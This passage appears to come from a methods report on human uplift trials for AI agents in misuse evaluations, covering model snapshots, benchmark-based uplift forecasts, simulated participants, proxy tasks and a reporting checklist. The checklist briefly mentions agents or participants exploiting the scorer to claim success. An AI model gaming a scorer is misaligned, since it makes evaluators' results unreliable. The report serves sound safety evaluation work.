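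The practitioners would prefer developers to guarantee a fixed version of the model, or snapshot, for the length of a study, with an identifier for the model and its settings. Researchers could access sensitive snapshots through a secure environment. These arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. A snapshot keeps the trial consistent, but customers move on to the next version, and other researchers can't repeat the work once the developer retires the old one.

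The control arm also changes over time because ordinary software keeps adding AI features, so "50 points over the internet" may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated in late 2025 that the best models were improving each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a trial published nine months after its model was chosen would be about three quarters of that difference out of date.

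### Forecasting uplift or repeating the trial

One practitioner noted that reviewers may ask for results with a newer model, but an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun". Researchers have proposed forecasting new models' uplift from tests without human participants, or running smaller trials more often.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

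U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer would calculate the forecast for every minor version and run a trial only for spot checks or when the forecast crossed a threshold. The obstacle is the lack of data. Their review of public evaluations contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, on differing tasks. A formula with four benchmarks would require estimating four weights, and usually a constant, from those nine points.

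Even benchmark scores are hard to predict for unusual models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, so a few tests could predict much of the rest. But the method couldn't reliably predict the scores of a model unlike any earlier one. Developers most need forecasts for such models, for instance the first agent that can complete a whole attack unaided.

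Benchmarks also measure the model alone, and the gap between the model's performance and what people achieve with it can change when the product becomes easier to use. Saturated benchmarks give the same score to models that may differ greatly in the uplift they provide. The agent-alone success rate on the trial's own task would probably be a better predictor than general benchmarks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes extracting benchmarks from rigorous, large-scale human studies, which would test the points where people got stuck. Teams should publish a forecast before each new trial so that others can see how often their forecasts are right.

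Simulated participants are an attractive way to enlarge a trial because they cost almost nothing. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example in which a study with 100 people has only a 52% chance of detecting a small effect, and shows how additional model responses raise that chance. More responses reduce random error but don't correct any systematic difference between simulated and real people. If simulated novices are too cooperative, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. Inexpensive runs are much safer in the agent-alone baseline, because it measures the software itself.

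Repeating a small human trial for each major model avoids these assumptions. A trial comparing an agent with a chatbot, with 33 novices in each arm, would cost about $15,000 before staff, equipment and containment. This assumes that each novice is paid $25 an hour for eight hours and that agent fees are up to $60 for each novice in the agent arm. METR's fixed-task pilot is a good template.

Small repeated trials can miss gradual change, however. With 50 people per model, a team would have 95% power to detect a rise from 60% to about 90%, but not a rise to 70%. If each trial compares a new model only with its predecessor, the errors also accumulate. Four comparisons with a standard error of 10 points each give a standard error of 20 points on the total change. Returning participants need new tasks each time, and new participants sometimes do too if the old tasks have leaked online.

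A workable schedule would be to run the agent alone on a fixed set of tasks for every new version, hold a small trial with novices for every major version, and include an internet-only arm at least once a year. A large jump in the agent-alone results should trigger a new trial immediately, and the developer should treat the old result as a lower limit until the new one is available.

Phased product launches are another source of data. When a company gives some customers a feature earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the customers, the delay resembles random assignment. Comparing the groups can show cheaply how quickly ordinary users learn to direct agents, but not what they would achieve on a misuse task.

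### From a safe task to real harm

A trial that uses a safe exercise in place of a dangerous task directly measures only how people perform on the exercise. To draw conclusions about the dangerous task, researchers need evidence that performance on the exercise predicts performance on that task.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring every task on features such as the reasoning, expertise and materials it requires, then using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would test whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on other safe tasks of known similarity before extending the claim to the dangerous task. The approach is promising because it replaces the phrase "similar skills" with a measure of similarity that others can check.

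The proposal's thresholds for a proxy are inconsistent. In one place, it asks that a proxy explain at least 25% of the variation in the other tasks, which means a correlation of 0.5. Its appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Its worked example uses invented coefficients that would give a proxy with zero similarity to the target a 68% chance of being valid. The proposal presents these numbers as an illustration, and they should not be used to justify a real proxy. The deeper difficulty is that researchers can't check the last step, from safe tasks to dangerous ones, without measuring what they are trying not to enable.

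Even a good proxy usually covers only part of an attack. Suppose an agent raises novices' success at one stage from 20% to 80%, and the chance of getting through all the other stages is 1%. If the stages are independent, the chance of a complete attack rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Both chances rise fourfold, but the gain is 60 percentage points for the stage and only 0.6 for the whole attack. If the agent also helps with the other stages, the ratio for the whole attack will be larger than the trial found. Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, which trials of volunteers don't measure.

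Simplifications can push a result in both directions. AISI's Zero Energy test had no defenders or safeguards, which made it easier than a real attack with the public product. AISI still calls its findings a conservative estimate, because unfamiliar behaviour by the models suggested that they could do more than the test showed. A report should list each difference between the proxy and the threat model and say whether it probably raises or lowers the result.

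### A checklist for a published trial

The checks below apply to any published trial in which novices directed an agent. The rows on sample size, range and claims of no uplift matter most when a result is reassuring, because a weak trial tends to find no uplift even when it exists.

| Check | What a sound report gives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The population, task, agent, alternative and period to which the result applies | "AI gives novices expert skills" |
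| Arms | A randomised internet or chatbot arm, and agent-alone runs with the exact opening instruction | Before-and-after figures only |
| Agent | Version, scaffold, tools, permissions, spending cap, safeguards, and any change during the trial | Only the name of the model |
| Participants | How staff checked their skills and AI experience, what training they had, and how many left each arm | "Novices" with no definition |
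| Control arm | How the team kept AI out, and what violations it found | No monitoring |
| Success | A rule written beforehand, including for exploits of the scorer | Participants or agents judged their own success |
| Time | Active human time and calendar time, with unfinished sessions included | Average time of those who finished |
| Sample size | The smallest effect that matters, the power to detect it, and a plan registered in advance | A sample size with no reason given |
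| Range | Raw counts for every arm | Nearly everyone failed, or the agent alone always succeeded |
| Analysis | Everyone analysed in the arm they were assigned to, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated tasks | Each agent run counted as a separate person |
| No uplift | A margin chosen beforehand, and evidence that the task could have shown an effect | "No significant difference" treated as proof of safety |
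| Stopped sessions | How many, why, and results under the most and least favourable assumptions | Stopped sessions left out |
| Age | Dates of data collection, and later agent-alone results on the same task | A verdict on current products from retired models |
| Proxy | The stages of the threat model that the task covers and those it leaves out | A jump from one exercise to a whole attack |
| Independence | Who paid, who ran the trial, and who could block publication | A developer's summary without methods |
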